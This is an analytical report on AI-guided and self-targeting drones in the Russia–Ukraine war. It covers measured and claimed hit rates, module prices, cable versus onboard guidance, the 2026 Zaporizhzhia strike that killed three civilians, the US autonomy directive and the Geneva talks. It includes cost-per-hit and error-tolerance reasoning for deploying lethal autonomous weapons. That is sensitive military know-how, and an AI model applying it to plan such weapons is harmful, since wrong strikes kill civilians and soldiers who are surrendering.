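The 80 percent figure was circulating before Ukraine used guided drones in large numbers. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets and new pilots as few as 10 percent. The official predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to around 80 percent. Kirichenko later gave the same 30–50 and 80 percent as the measured effect of AI. The prediction may have been right, but some later reports may also have repeated it as if it were a measured result.

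One brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent with The Fourth Law's module, according to preliminary data cited by DroneXL. In another trial of the module, the first ten launches all hit their targets, RBC-Ukraine reports. Ten hits out of ten would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 74 percent, so the module clearly worked in those conditions. The trial doesn't show how well it works in fog or woodland, or with less enthusiastic crews.

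Other users were disappointed. The National Guard commander called his own tests "quite inconclusive" and said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also hit 80 percent of the time. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years told reporters that the technology was still "raw" and gave mediocre results on small front-line drones, though better ones on winged drones. Technicians in the Khartia Brigade, which uses the Bumblebee and praises it, told Chivers that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

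Expensive drones can also perform poorly. In early 2026 the newspaper Die Welt reported that many HX-2 drones from Helsing, a German company, had crashed soon after take-off or failed to fly during tests in Ukraine in 2025, and that few had hit their targets. According to DW, Helsing rejected the reports and called the first results "encouraging".

By July 2026, AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Axe credits it with helping medium-range winged drones hit Russian supply convoys from the spring of 2026. The 86 percent arrival rate of Ukraine's medium-range campaign in July combines guided and unguided drones, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from software.

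Ukraine could settle whether drones with onboard guidance hit more often than those without it. Units earn an extra reward point for each confirmed target they destroy with certain guided drones (at least one model qualifies), so officials must already identify some of these hits. Officials would need to match the hits with launches, which crews now record in a digital log. If the ministry assigned the two kinds of drone to crews at random, about 55 launches of each would usually be enough to tell a hit rate of 75 percent from one of 50 percent.

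### What the makers charge and claim

The Fourth Law sells one of the cheapest modules, at $50 to $100 according to CSIS. In Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, the company claims that the module raises mission success two- to fivefold for 10 to 20 percent more money. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that the company and the drone maker Vyriy also announced a complete guided drone for 18,500 hryvnias, or $448 according to UNITED24 Media. The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold gain for this drone at about 10 percent more cost. If the module costs $70, as DroneXL reports, the rest of the drone costs $378, and guidance adds 19 percent.

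Night vision seems to cost more than guidance. *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, from razomua.media, lists a guided FPV drone with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias, or about $1,160. It is a different drone, so the camera may not explain all of the price difference. Even so, cheap guidance software is of limited use at night without an expensive camera.

The makers' claims for volume are harder to compare, because some count modules and others count users or flights.

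| Maker | Product | Claimed performance | Claimed volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law | Module for FPV drones | Two to five times as many successful missions | Over 50 units use its products |
| NORDA Dynamics | Module for FPV drones | Lock from up to 2,000 metres | Over 50,000 modules by the end of 2025 |
| X-Drone | Guidance software, including for long-range drones | Hits on oil tanks, fuel trains and radars | Over 30,000 weapons by late 2025 |
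| Eric Schmidt's drone venture | Bumblebee attack drone | Over 70 percent direct hits | Over 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 |
| ZIR | Module for many types of drone | Lock from 1 kilometre, accurate to about 90 centimetres | No figure |

dev.ua's *Ukrainian The Fourth Law has attracted investment from Axon* gives the number of units using The Fourth Law's products. The company has designed its module for production of hundreds of thousands a month, but it still hopes to reach that capacity, so the figure is little guide to how many it has shipped. American money has also gone into guidance through the Pentagon's deployment of Skynode S, an Auterion module, which DroneXL puts at $50 million.

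### The goal for 2025

Ukraine started small, buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. That November, the government ordered a first batch of 3,000 drones with machine vision. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number of guided drones could be much higher. The government had published no target, but Bondar estimated that it wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

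Breaking Defense calculated that this would mean about a million guided drones. If half of the drones became four times as accurate and the total stayed the same, hits would rise 2.5-fold. Even with twice as many drones, hits would rise only fivefold, so Breaking Defense's estimate of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" is too high.

Ukraine almost certainly missed the goal. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. In November Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of them on thousands of drones. At the end of the year Chivers found that drones under full human control were still "far more abundant" and caused most battlefield wounds. DroneXL described terminal guidance as "fairly standard" on FPV drones in October, but that may mean only that many units had access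 to it.

The makers' own numbers support the same conclusion. NORDA's 50,000 modules and X-Drone's 30,000 weapons add up to about 2 percent of the more than 4 million drones that Ukraine made in 2025. This leaves out The Fourth Law, Auterion and dozens of smaller systems. Even if these others supplied five times as many as NORDA and X-Drone combined, the total share would be only about 12 percent. But even 80,000 is eight times the known purchase for 2024, so guidance was spreading much faster than drone production was growing.

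Low prices were evidently not enough to make onboard guidance spread quickly. Oleksii Babenko, the head of Vyriy, said before launching the guided drone that machine vision "isn't developing as fast as we'd expected". CSIS found that fitting one company's module to a new drone design took several weeks to a month because each design needs its own adjustments, and Ukraine has hundreds of drone makers. Units that had tried an early version and disliked it also had little reason to try again soon.

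The government has since given units a strong incentive to use guided drones. The extra point for a hit with Vyriy's guided drone is worth about 10,000 hryvnias in equipment, while guidance adds roughly 1,700 to 2,900 hryvnias to the drone's price. A unit that hit with 29 percent of its launches would therefore recover the added cost even if the module didn't improve its accuracy. This should speed up adoption, but it also makes sales a poor guide to how well the modules work.

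When the two companies launched the drone, The Fourth Law's founder expected most front-line drones to have similar autonomy within six to nine months. Axe's report suggests that guided drones had become common by July 2026, but it gives no share, and no official count is public.

Russia has had a similar experience. It added a lock-on function to the Lancet in 2023, ran into faults, and by early 2025 was using it in about a third of Lancet attacks. In May 2025 Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that can finish an attack by itself once an operator has chosen the target.

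### The cable as a rival

A fibre-optic drone's cable protects its link from jamming for the whole flight and keeps hills from blocking the picture. Armies have guided missiles by wire for decades. Russia began using fibre-optic drones effectively in mid-2024, and Ukraine then raced to catch up.

Both armies turned to cable partly because machine vision was not ready. A cable needs no training images and works against any target the pilot can see. The pilot keeps a clear view to the end and can aim at a weak spot or break off the attack.

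Vivdych reported that fibre-optic drones make up 70 percent of the drones in Ukraine's National Guard, which leaves at most 30 percent without a cable. Even if all of those had terminal guidance, guided drones would be a minority in the National Guard unless it also puts the software on drones with a cable. Ukraine's other forces may differ, but the National Guard's choice shows that an army can tolerate many misses and still prefer a pilot to software when it has a cheap way to keep the pilot connected.

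Fibre-optic cables for drones are also getting longer. In 2026 a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia (Safronov, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, 2026). Drones may not fly that far with them, because a longer cable weighs more and is more likely to snag or break. In November Russian forces stepped up their use of winged Molniya drones on cables, which fly at about 50 metres and are hard to detect (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

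### When guidance beats cable

| | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from jamming | The whole flight | From the moment the pilot marks a target |
| Range | The length of the reel, with weight as the price of more | The drone's own range, if it can cross jammed areas |
| Added price | Depends on length and on the price of fibre | About $50 to $100 for a cheap module |
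| Supply | Mostly Chinese fibre | Imported chips and cameras |
| Pilot | Flies all the way to the target | Flies to the target area and marks the target |
| Hidden or camouflaged targets | Better, because a person looks until the end | Worse |

On cost alone, the choice depends on the extra price of the cable and on the two hit rates. Let c be the price of the basic drone, m the price of the module and k the added price of the cable, and let the hit rates be p_g with guidance and p_f with fibre. Guidance gives the cheaper hit if

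k > (c + m) × p_f/p_g − c.

Suppose a basic drone costs $400, a guidance module adds $75, and a fibre-optic drone hits 80 percent of the time. If the guided drone hits equally often, it costs less per hit whenever the fibre-optic cable adds more than $75. If it hits 60 percent of the time, the cable has to add more than about $230 for the guided drone to cost less per hit, and at 40 percent, more than $550. The rise in fibre prices in 2026 therefore strengthened the case for onboard guidance. These hit rates are only illustrative, because there is no published comparison of the two from the same crews.

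The shortage of pilots is a clearer reason to use software. A front-line drone often takes more than 20 minutes to reach its target, so a pilot who flies each one by cable can make at most three attacks an hour. Another Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering, has developed software that lets one pilot launch dozens of drones, send them to an area and keep them hovering there. Pilots then take over the drones one after another for the attack. Dozens of drones on cables in the same area would be much harder to manage.

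Onboard guidance is also the better option at distances where a cable reel becomes too heavy. X-Drone's founder told Chivers that a small error at the end of a 500-kilometre flight wastes the whole mission. One pilot flew more than 100 missions in 2025 with medium-range drones that used the company's software for the final attack. A long-range drone can carry a better camera and computer than an FPV drone, and these make up a smaller share of its price.

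This may be why AI guidance spread to medium-range drones in 2026 while the National Guard was switching to cable. But Ukraine builds only tens of thousands of medium-range drones a year. Even if it built 50,000 in 2026 and put guidance on every one, they would make up less than one percent of its total drone output. Guided drones will become the majority only if the crews who fly FPV drones a few kilometres from the front, where cable works best, adopt the software.

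## Drones that choose their own targets, and the rules on them

Russia and Ukraine have both tested self-targeting drones in combat. In the best-documented case, a Russian one killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Neither army was known to use such drones on a large scale that summer, even though the small computers that run them cost only a few hundred dollars. The main obstacles are errors that remain unacceptable even at a low price. The law can give users more reason to avoid those errors, but only if they fear the consequences of breaking it.

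| Date | Place | Weapon | Who describes it as choosing its own targets | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2021 | Libya | Turkish Kargu-2 | Some analysts | Weak, and the maker disputes it |
| Mid-2024 | Near Chasiv Yar | Ten Ukrainian quadcopters | One developer | Weak |
| From February 2025 | Ukraine | Russian V2U | Ukrainian intelligence | Moderate for the ability, weak for its use |
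| By July 2026 | Crimea | A Ukrainian drone | A former defence minister | Moderate |
| July 6, 2026 | Zaporizhzhia | Russian Molniya | Investigators who examined wreckage | Fairly strong |
| December 2, 2026 | Kyiv | Russian jet-powered drones | Officials and analysts | Weak for any single drone |

### Claims from before 2026

Weapons that find their own targets are older than the war in Ukraine. Tan points out that Israel's Harpy could detect and attack radars in the early 1990s. But a radar gives off a strong, distinctive signal, while a drone with a camera has to recognise a vehicle or person by its appearance.

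A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters with the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, while it had no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the whole strike. The lack of a data link doesn't settle the question, because an operator could have marked a target before the connection ended.

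In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim about a Ukrainian test two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), from the same journal, adds that the drones cut their communications link in a "Terminator mode", then searched and attacked without human input.

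The claim comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones and has a commercial interest in the technology. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Drones without a communications link can't send back pictures of their strikes, so someone would have had to see the two deaths another way, perhaps through a reconnaissance drone. If the ten drones hit nothing else, at most two succeeded, no better than ordinary FPV crews manage.

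The test was apparently a one-off. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that it must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. That is possible, but Ukraine could also have stopped for legal or political reasons.

Russia deployed the V2U, another attack drone, in February 2025. Tan reports that it can apparently find, select and attack a target with no operator. This describes the drone's ability, not a particular strike, and armies sometimes leave such abilities unused. For example, Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack.

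### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, said in an interview for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets by using it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone had no radio connection to a pilot, and Ukraine had not yet mass-produced it.

Fedorov had led the ministry until that month, so he was well placed to know. But he also said he might work on this weapon, among other technologies, if he moved to a private company, which gave him a reason to promote it. The interview didn't include the number of launches or hits, so it shows that the tests took place but not how well the drone worked.

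Crimea is a sensible place for such a test because it is far from Ukraine's front-line troops. But many civilians live there, and a drone could mistake a civilian truck for a military one and kill people Ukraine wants to liberate. No one had reported deaths from the tests by late August.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russia sent about six Molniyas, small winged drones that look like model aircraft, towards Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. Operators had programmed one to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise from training images.

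The drone failed to get around a building near the gas station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The New York Times published these findings in August 2026. For *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer interviewed drone experts, military commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians.

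People chose the gas station, so "guided entirely by AI" is an overstatement. The drone is close to the US Department of Defense's boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It was arguably semi-autonomous if the operators had selected that gas station as the target and the software only decided which part of it to hit, but autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised in the area. Ukrainian officials say the drone's code listed kinds of object to attack, which fits the second description better.

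### How investigators inferred autonomy

An autonomous drone can look exactly like one that follows a fixed route, so investigators had to combine several clues. Meduza's summary of the *NYT* report lists most of them.

| What investigators found | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group | No pilot was steering by radio | A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no pilot either |
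| A video camera with no means of sending pictures | Software on board used the pictures | The software used them only to navigate |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could run object recognition | The computer ran navigation or terminal guidance |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone compared the ground with a map | This clue concerns only the route |
| Code naming types of target | The software could pick a target by type | Officials misread the code, or the function was switched off |

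Only the code is direct evidence of who chose the target, but it is also the hardest clue for outsiders to check, since the account of its contents comes from Ukrainian officials. The computer's presence is better established, because reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

The drone that killed the three civilians was not one of those two, and Meduza notes that its wreckage doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. Accounts also differ on where the readable computer came from. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says experts found the computers in other Russian drones.

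The drone hit a wall, perhaps because it had recognised a propane tank and steered straight at it, or because it was slightly off course. The crash therefore adds little evidence about whether the software could find a tank. Hitting one in the middle of a large site would have been some evidence that it could. Investigators can be fairly confident that Russia was testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia, but less confident about what the software did in the last seconds of this flight.

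Other evidence suggests a wider Russian programme. Before July 6, Ukraine had found drones with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. It said the tests in Zaporizhzhia had begun in May. In August, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding the same Nvidia module in a new cruise missile, the S-71M. The module dated from March 2025, after broad Western export restrictions had taken effect. Nvidia doesn't sell the modules in Russia, but resellers in other countries sell them.

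Investigators were also lucky that several drones failed to explode and that no one had encrypted the computer. A self-targeting drone that works as intended destroys most of the evidence, and a drone without a data link leaves no video or operator's log for a court to examine. As Small Wars Journal observes, this lack of evidence makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny.

### Why Russia could tolerate the miss

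Russia lost one light drone and a computer worth a few hundred dollars in the failed attack. Local air-defence officials say Russia had been aiming its test drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. An army that sends explosives to a gas station in a city has accepted that people nearby may die. A wrong strike would have done almost no harm to Russia as the user, so the formula for a tolerable wrong-target rate put almost no limit on how often the drone could hit the wrong target.

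A direct hit could have set off the propane tanks and killed more than three people. The law protects a gas station as a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even a perfectly accurate strike may therefore have been unlawful, and better recognition software can't correct a decision to attack the wrong kind of place.

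### The strikes on Kyiv

Russian drones killed 10 people and injured 59 in a daylight attack on central Kyiv on December 2, 2026, according to *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026). Kryzhanivska reports that the drones used an autonomous guidance system. This doesn't necessarily mean they chose their own targets, because Russian drones also use onboard guidance to navigate when satellite signals are jammed.

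The Financial Times, as summarised by vlasti.net, reported the next day that Russia was increasingly using drones with AI target detection against Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said a jammed drone might either keep looking for a target as long as it has fuel, which is the standard program, or strike wherever it is. He also said that jamming could neither bring the drones down nor redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

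A drone that loses its guidance can be programmed to find a target with recognition software or simply to dive. Both programs are dangerous in a city, but only the first makes the drone self-targeting. If a jammed drone hits an apartment building, investigators can't tell from the damage alone which program it was running.

Russia may also have intended some of the hits. Drones damaged a car park by the National Opera and the German embassy opposite. Rob Lee, a military analyst, saw the more frequent attacks on the city centre as a change in Russian tactics, and the head of Ukraine's presidential office accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions. A missile programmed with the coordinates could have caused the same damage without AI.

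Kryzhanivska cites another analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia uses Ukrainian cities as a test range. By this account, Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, partly to adjust their optical guidance, and used residents' videos to assess the damage. Daylight helps a camera, but it also brings more people onto the streets, so Russia may have chosen it mainly to frighten them. The evidence is much weaker than in Zaporizhzhia because the available accounts rest on officials and analysts, not on wreckage from the attack.

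### What keeps these drones from mass use

Hardware is no longer the main obstacle to drones that choose their own targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, argues that existing computers and software can find, classify and attack targets without an operator. In the Kh-101, an older Russian cruise missile, the guidance computer that compares the ground with stored images weighs about 20 kilograms. A board the size of a credit card can now do the same job.

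The computer is still a large expense for the smallest drones. A $300 module would add 75 percent to the price of a $400 FPV drone, and the hit rate would have to rise from 15 to about 26 percent to keep the cost per hit the same. The same module would add only 0.6 percent to the price of a $50,000 long-range drone. The long-range drone would also benefit more, because it often flies beyond any radio link. Without a link, it can attack only places with known coordinates, unless its software can find moving targets.

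Molfar and AIN also argue that even if the algorithms were wrong 25 percent of the time, the number of drones would make up for it. That is true if "wrong" means a miss, because the cost per hit is only a third higher with a 75 percent hit rate than with a perfect one. But if a quarter of the drones hit the wrong people, launching a thousand would produce 250 wrong strikes, and launching more would add to that number.

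Such mistakes are likely near the front, because the two armies' soldiers are often close together and current software can't reliably tell them apart. Kramer reports that analysts describe the front as overlapping zones in which either side can kill anyone who moves. A crew could limit the search to an area it believed held only enemies, but it would need to know where its own patrols, drivers and medics were throughout the flight.

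The problem is harder for Ukraine than for Russia because errors that kill civilians would largely kill Ukrainians, as craigssmith points out in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. The article also describes how the crew's decision changes from approving an attack on a particular person or vehicle to approving attacks on anything the software recognises within an area. One wrong assumption about that area can then affect every drone the crew sends there.

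A crew can't recall a drone that has no link, so the drone will carry on after a surrender or a ceasefire unless its own software stops it. A time limit on the search would reduce this risk, but the drone would miss many of the targets that made the search worthwhile.

Without a link, the user also loses feedback. A pilot's video shows what the drone hit and, often, why it missed. When a self-targeting drone sends nothing back after launch, the user may not know whether it hit a tank, a tree or a family car. If observers saw the results of only one flight in five, an army would need about 21,500 launches to observe the 4,300 flights required to show that fewer than 0.07 percent hit the wrong target. The unobserved flights might also be the ones over woods or buildings, where mistakes are most likely.

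Ukrainian crews also need feedback because they earn no reward points for unrecorded hits. A second drone could film the attack, but it would need its own crew and a working link, which would remove some of the benefit of autonomy.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Distinction, one of the three duties that the law of war attaches to every attack, protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, as well as civilians. Software that recognises uniforms would therefore not be enough, because these soldiers can wear the same uniform as those an army may lawfully attack.

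If the drone can't judge whether an attack is proportionate, the commander has to do so before launch. This is feasible for a short attack on an isolated trench but much harder for a long search over a town, where the commander doesn't know in advance what the target will be or who will be near it.

The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Because the duty covers only what is feasible, artillery is not illegal just because nobody can call back a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two at a place the crew chose, while a self-targeting drone may search for much longer and attack something its crew never saw.

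Sources differ on whether a person must approve every target. Small Wars Journal says the law requires human judgment on all three duties. craigssmith says the law doesn't explicitly require a human to make every final targeting decision. Both can be right, since a commander can exercise judgment by setting the area, the duration and the kind of target. The commander then remains responsible for the result, although lawyers may find it hard to divide blame among the commander, the manufacturer and the programmers.

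Kramer reports that some experts think the law should eventually favour autonomous weapons. They argue that an AI weapon is safer than an ordinary bomb or shell because it can look at what it is about to hit. This would be an advantage if the weapon replaced artillery fired into the same area and could break off an attack. The argument is weaker if the weapon replaces a human-piloted drone, because the pilot can also look at the target.

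These duties discourage an army from making wrong strikes only if it expects to face prosecution, lose military aid or have a weapons programme suspended for breaking them.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense allows autonomous weapons, but its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told the UN in 2016 that it had left this phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

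The other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Under this rule, a drone could search until it ran out of fuel only if its commander meant it to search that long. A drone with no link to an operator would have to stop at those limits because it couldn't ask for input.

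Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The requirement covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a drone that would choose its own target only after losing its link isn't exempt. Weapons that operators supervise while they defend a base, ship or vehicle don't need this approval if they attack objects and not people.

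An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. This is a modest burden for a missile that stays the same for years, but Ukrainian drone makers change their products within weeks. If retraining the recognition software counted as a substantial change, senior officials might have to review the same cheap drone several times a year. In 2023 Breaking Defense reported that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

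The directive also leaves some cases unclear. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The drones could search for them one by one, but it is uncertain whether the scattered tanks would still count as the targets a person selected, or who would be responsible if the drones attacked something else.

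Outsiders can't easily see how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no official denial that it had.

These rules may soon become looser. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update by September 3 and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Scholars were still quoting the 2023 text in November, so its requirements are the latest that can be described with confidence.

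In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. After an incident in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases there or the right to fly over that country. Gallego added that an enemy could manipulate a weapon to cause such an incident. A single wrong strike by a cheap drone could therefore do far more strategic damage than the drone could do to an enemy, so the United States has a strong reason to test more carefully than Russia does.

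### Ukraine's stated policy

Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role in using force. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in "the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, that ban would forbid the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys and rewards its crews for using. Tom's Hardware more plausibly describes the ban as covering fully autonomous final targeting of humans.

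The tests in Crimea may not break this policy, because testing a weapon isn't the same as fielding it, and Fedorov didn't say whether the drone attacked people or only vehicles and equipment. But Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rules.

Ukraine has a strong military reason to use drones that choose their own targets. Russia has more soldiers and heavily jams drone signals, and a drone that needs no pilot would help against both. But Ukraine depends on foreign governments for much of its money and has its own people living on both sides of the front, so it has more to lose than Russia from drones that hit the wrong people.

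### The agreement in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028. The countries postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

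The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work should establish which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones countries could regulate instead.

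A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts support at 98 states. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

Supporters of a binding agreement argue that governments wrote the existing laws for human decisions, and that general duties such as proportionality are too vague to stop an army from handing more of those decisions to software. An agreement could set a clear limit, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and ease the pressure on each country to follow its rivals. Small Wars Journal warns that once one army shows that such weapons work, even governments that would rather keep people in control will find it hard to refuse them.

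Russia maintains that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Both positions have a reasonable argument behind them. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to an attack whatever weapon carries it out. A precise ban written in 2028 might soon be out of date, and it might bind only the countries that intend to obey it. Small Wars Journal recommends international standards for testing and accountability instead of a total ban.

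The attack in Zaporizhzhia supports parts of both arguments. If Russia deliberately sent a drone to destroy a civilian gas station, existing law already forbade the attack, and a new rule on autonomy wouldn't have made it any more illegal. But the law didn't prevent it, and the lack of a pilot or any record of the final decision makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

A binding rule would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can let a drone that required a person's approval choose its own targets. Governments could require each drone to record how it selected its target, which would work for aircraft that return to base. But a one-way drone would have to transmit the record before it exploded, and armies want self-targeting drones largely for places where jamming makes transmission impossible.

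## Which military tasks tolerate unreliable AI soonest

Armies can tolerate unreliable AI soonest in interceptor drones, because most of the things they could hit by mistake in Ukraine's sky have nobody on board. Mistakes by ground robots that carry supplies do even less harm, but driving across a battlefield is harder for software than flying through clear air. Nuclear warning comes last, since one false alarm could start a war that kills millions.

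### Six tests

Six questions help to show how early imperfect software becomes useful in a task:

1. What does a miss cost?
2. What does a strike on the wrong target cost the user?
3. Can the user try again?
4. How cluttered is the scene?
5. Could a person do the job in time, over a link that works?
6. Can the user measure the results?

A weapon's low price makes misses affordable but hardly reduces the harm of hitting the wrong people, so a task can tolerate one kind of error and not the other. Cluttered surroundings give software more chances to mistake one thing for another. If a pilot can already do the job, the software has to do it better, but if no pilot can, software that works a third of the time may be better than nothing. An army that measures its results can also notice when the software gets worse.

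In the table, "good" means that the answer favours early use of unreliable AI.

| Task | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrong target | Second try | Clutter | Person too slow or cut off | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting attack drones | Good | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Long-range strikes on isolated fixed sites | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Carrying supplies by ground robot | Mixed | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed | Good |
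| Attacking vehicles in the emptied zone near the front | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Attacking warships with sea drones | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Good | Poor | Good |
| Proposing targets | Good | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Poor |
| Attacking individual soldiers | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Mixed | Poor |
| Attacking targets in cities | Mixed | Poor | Good | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
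| Attacking crewed aircraft | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Nuclear warning and command | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |

The order is a judgment and not a sum of the marks, because a disastrous wrong strike can outweigh several good answers.

### Why interceptor drones come first

A Shahed appears on an interceptor's camera as a dark or warm shape against the sky, with no trees to hide it. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so there are no airliners to confuse it with. Radar and sound sensors show the crew roughly where to look, and the software then has to recognise only a few kinds of aircraft.

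Decoys are also less of a problem in the air than on the ground. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that foam-and-plywood decoys make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. An interceptor that hits a decoy wastes a few thousand dollars but still hits a Russian drone.

Air Force Times puts the price of an interceptor at $3,000 to $5,000, a Shahed at as little as $35,000 and a Patriot missile at more than $3 million. At those prices, a defender who fires one Patriot at one Shahed spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. Estimates of the Shahed's price vary widely, and UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 with Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* (2026) says it can exceed $100,000. The interceptor is cheaper than even the lowest estimate.

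Success rates are harder to establish. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that more than 60 percent of interceptor missions succeed, and President Zelensky has said 68 percent. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones* (2026) quotes Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as saying that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, which is a success rate of about 24 percent per sortie. The higher rates may leave out flights on which the pilot never found a target.

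Interceptors are economical even at the lower success rate. If every sortie used up an interceptor, each kill in February cost $12,500 to $21,000, still less than the cheapest Shahed. At a 60 percent success rate, a kill would cost $5,000 to $8,300. The council claims that shooting down a Shahed with an interceptor costs over 25 times less than with a Western missile, which is plausible at either rate.

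An interception is worth the damage it prevents, not the price of the drone it destroys. If a Shahed would do only $35,000 of damage, a $5,000 interceptor would pay for itself at any success rate above about 14 percent. A Shahed that hits a power station can do far more damage, so an interceptor can be worth launching at an even lower success rate.

A miss can lead to serious damage if nothing else stops the Shahed, so a second try is important. If attempts fail independently, defenders need nine interceptors for a 90 percent chance of stopping one drone when each interceptor has a 24 percent success rate, and three when the rate is 60 percent. Guns, jammers and missiles give them further chances.

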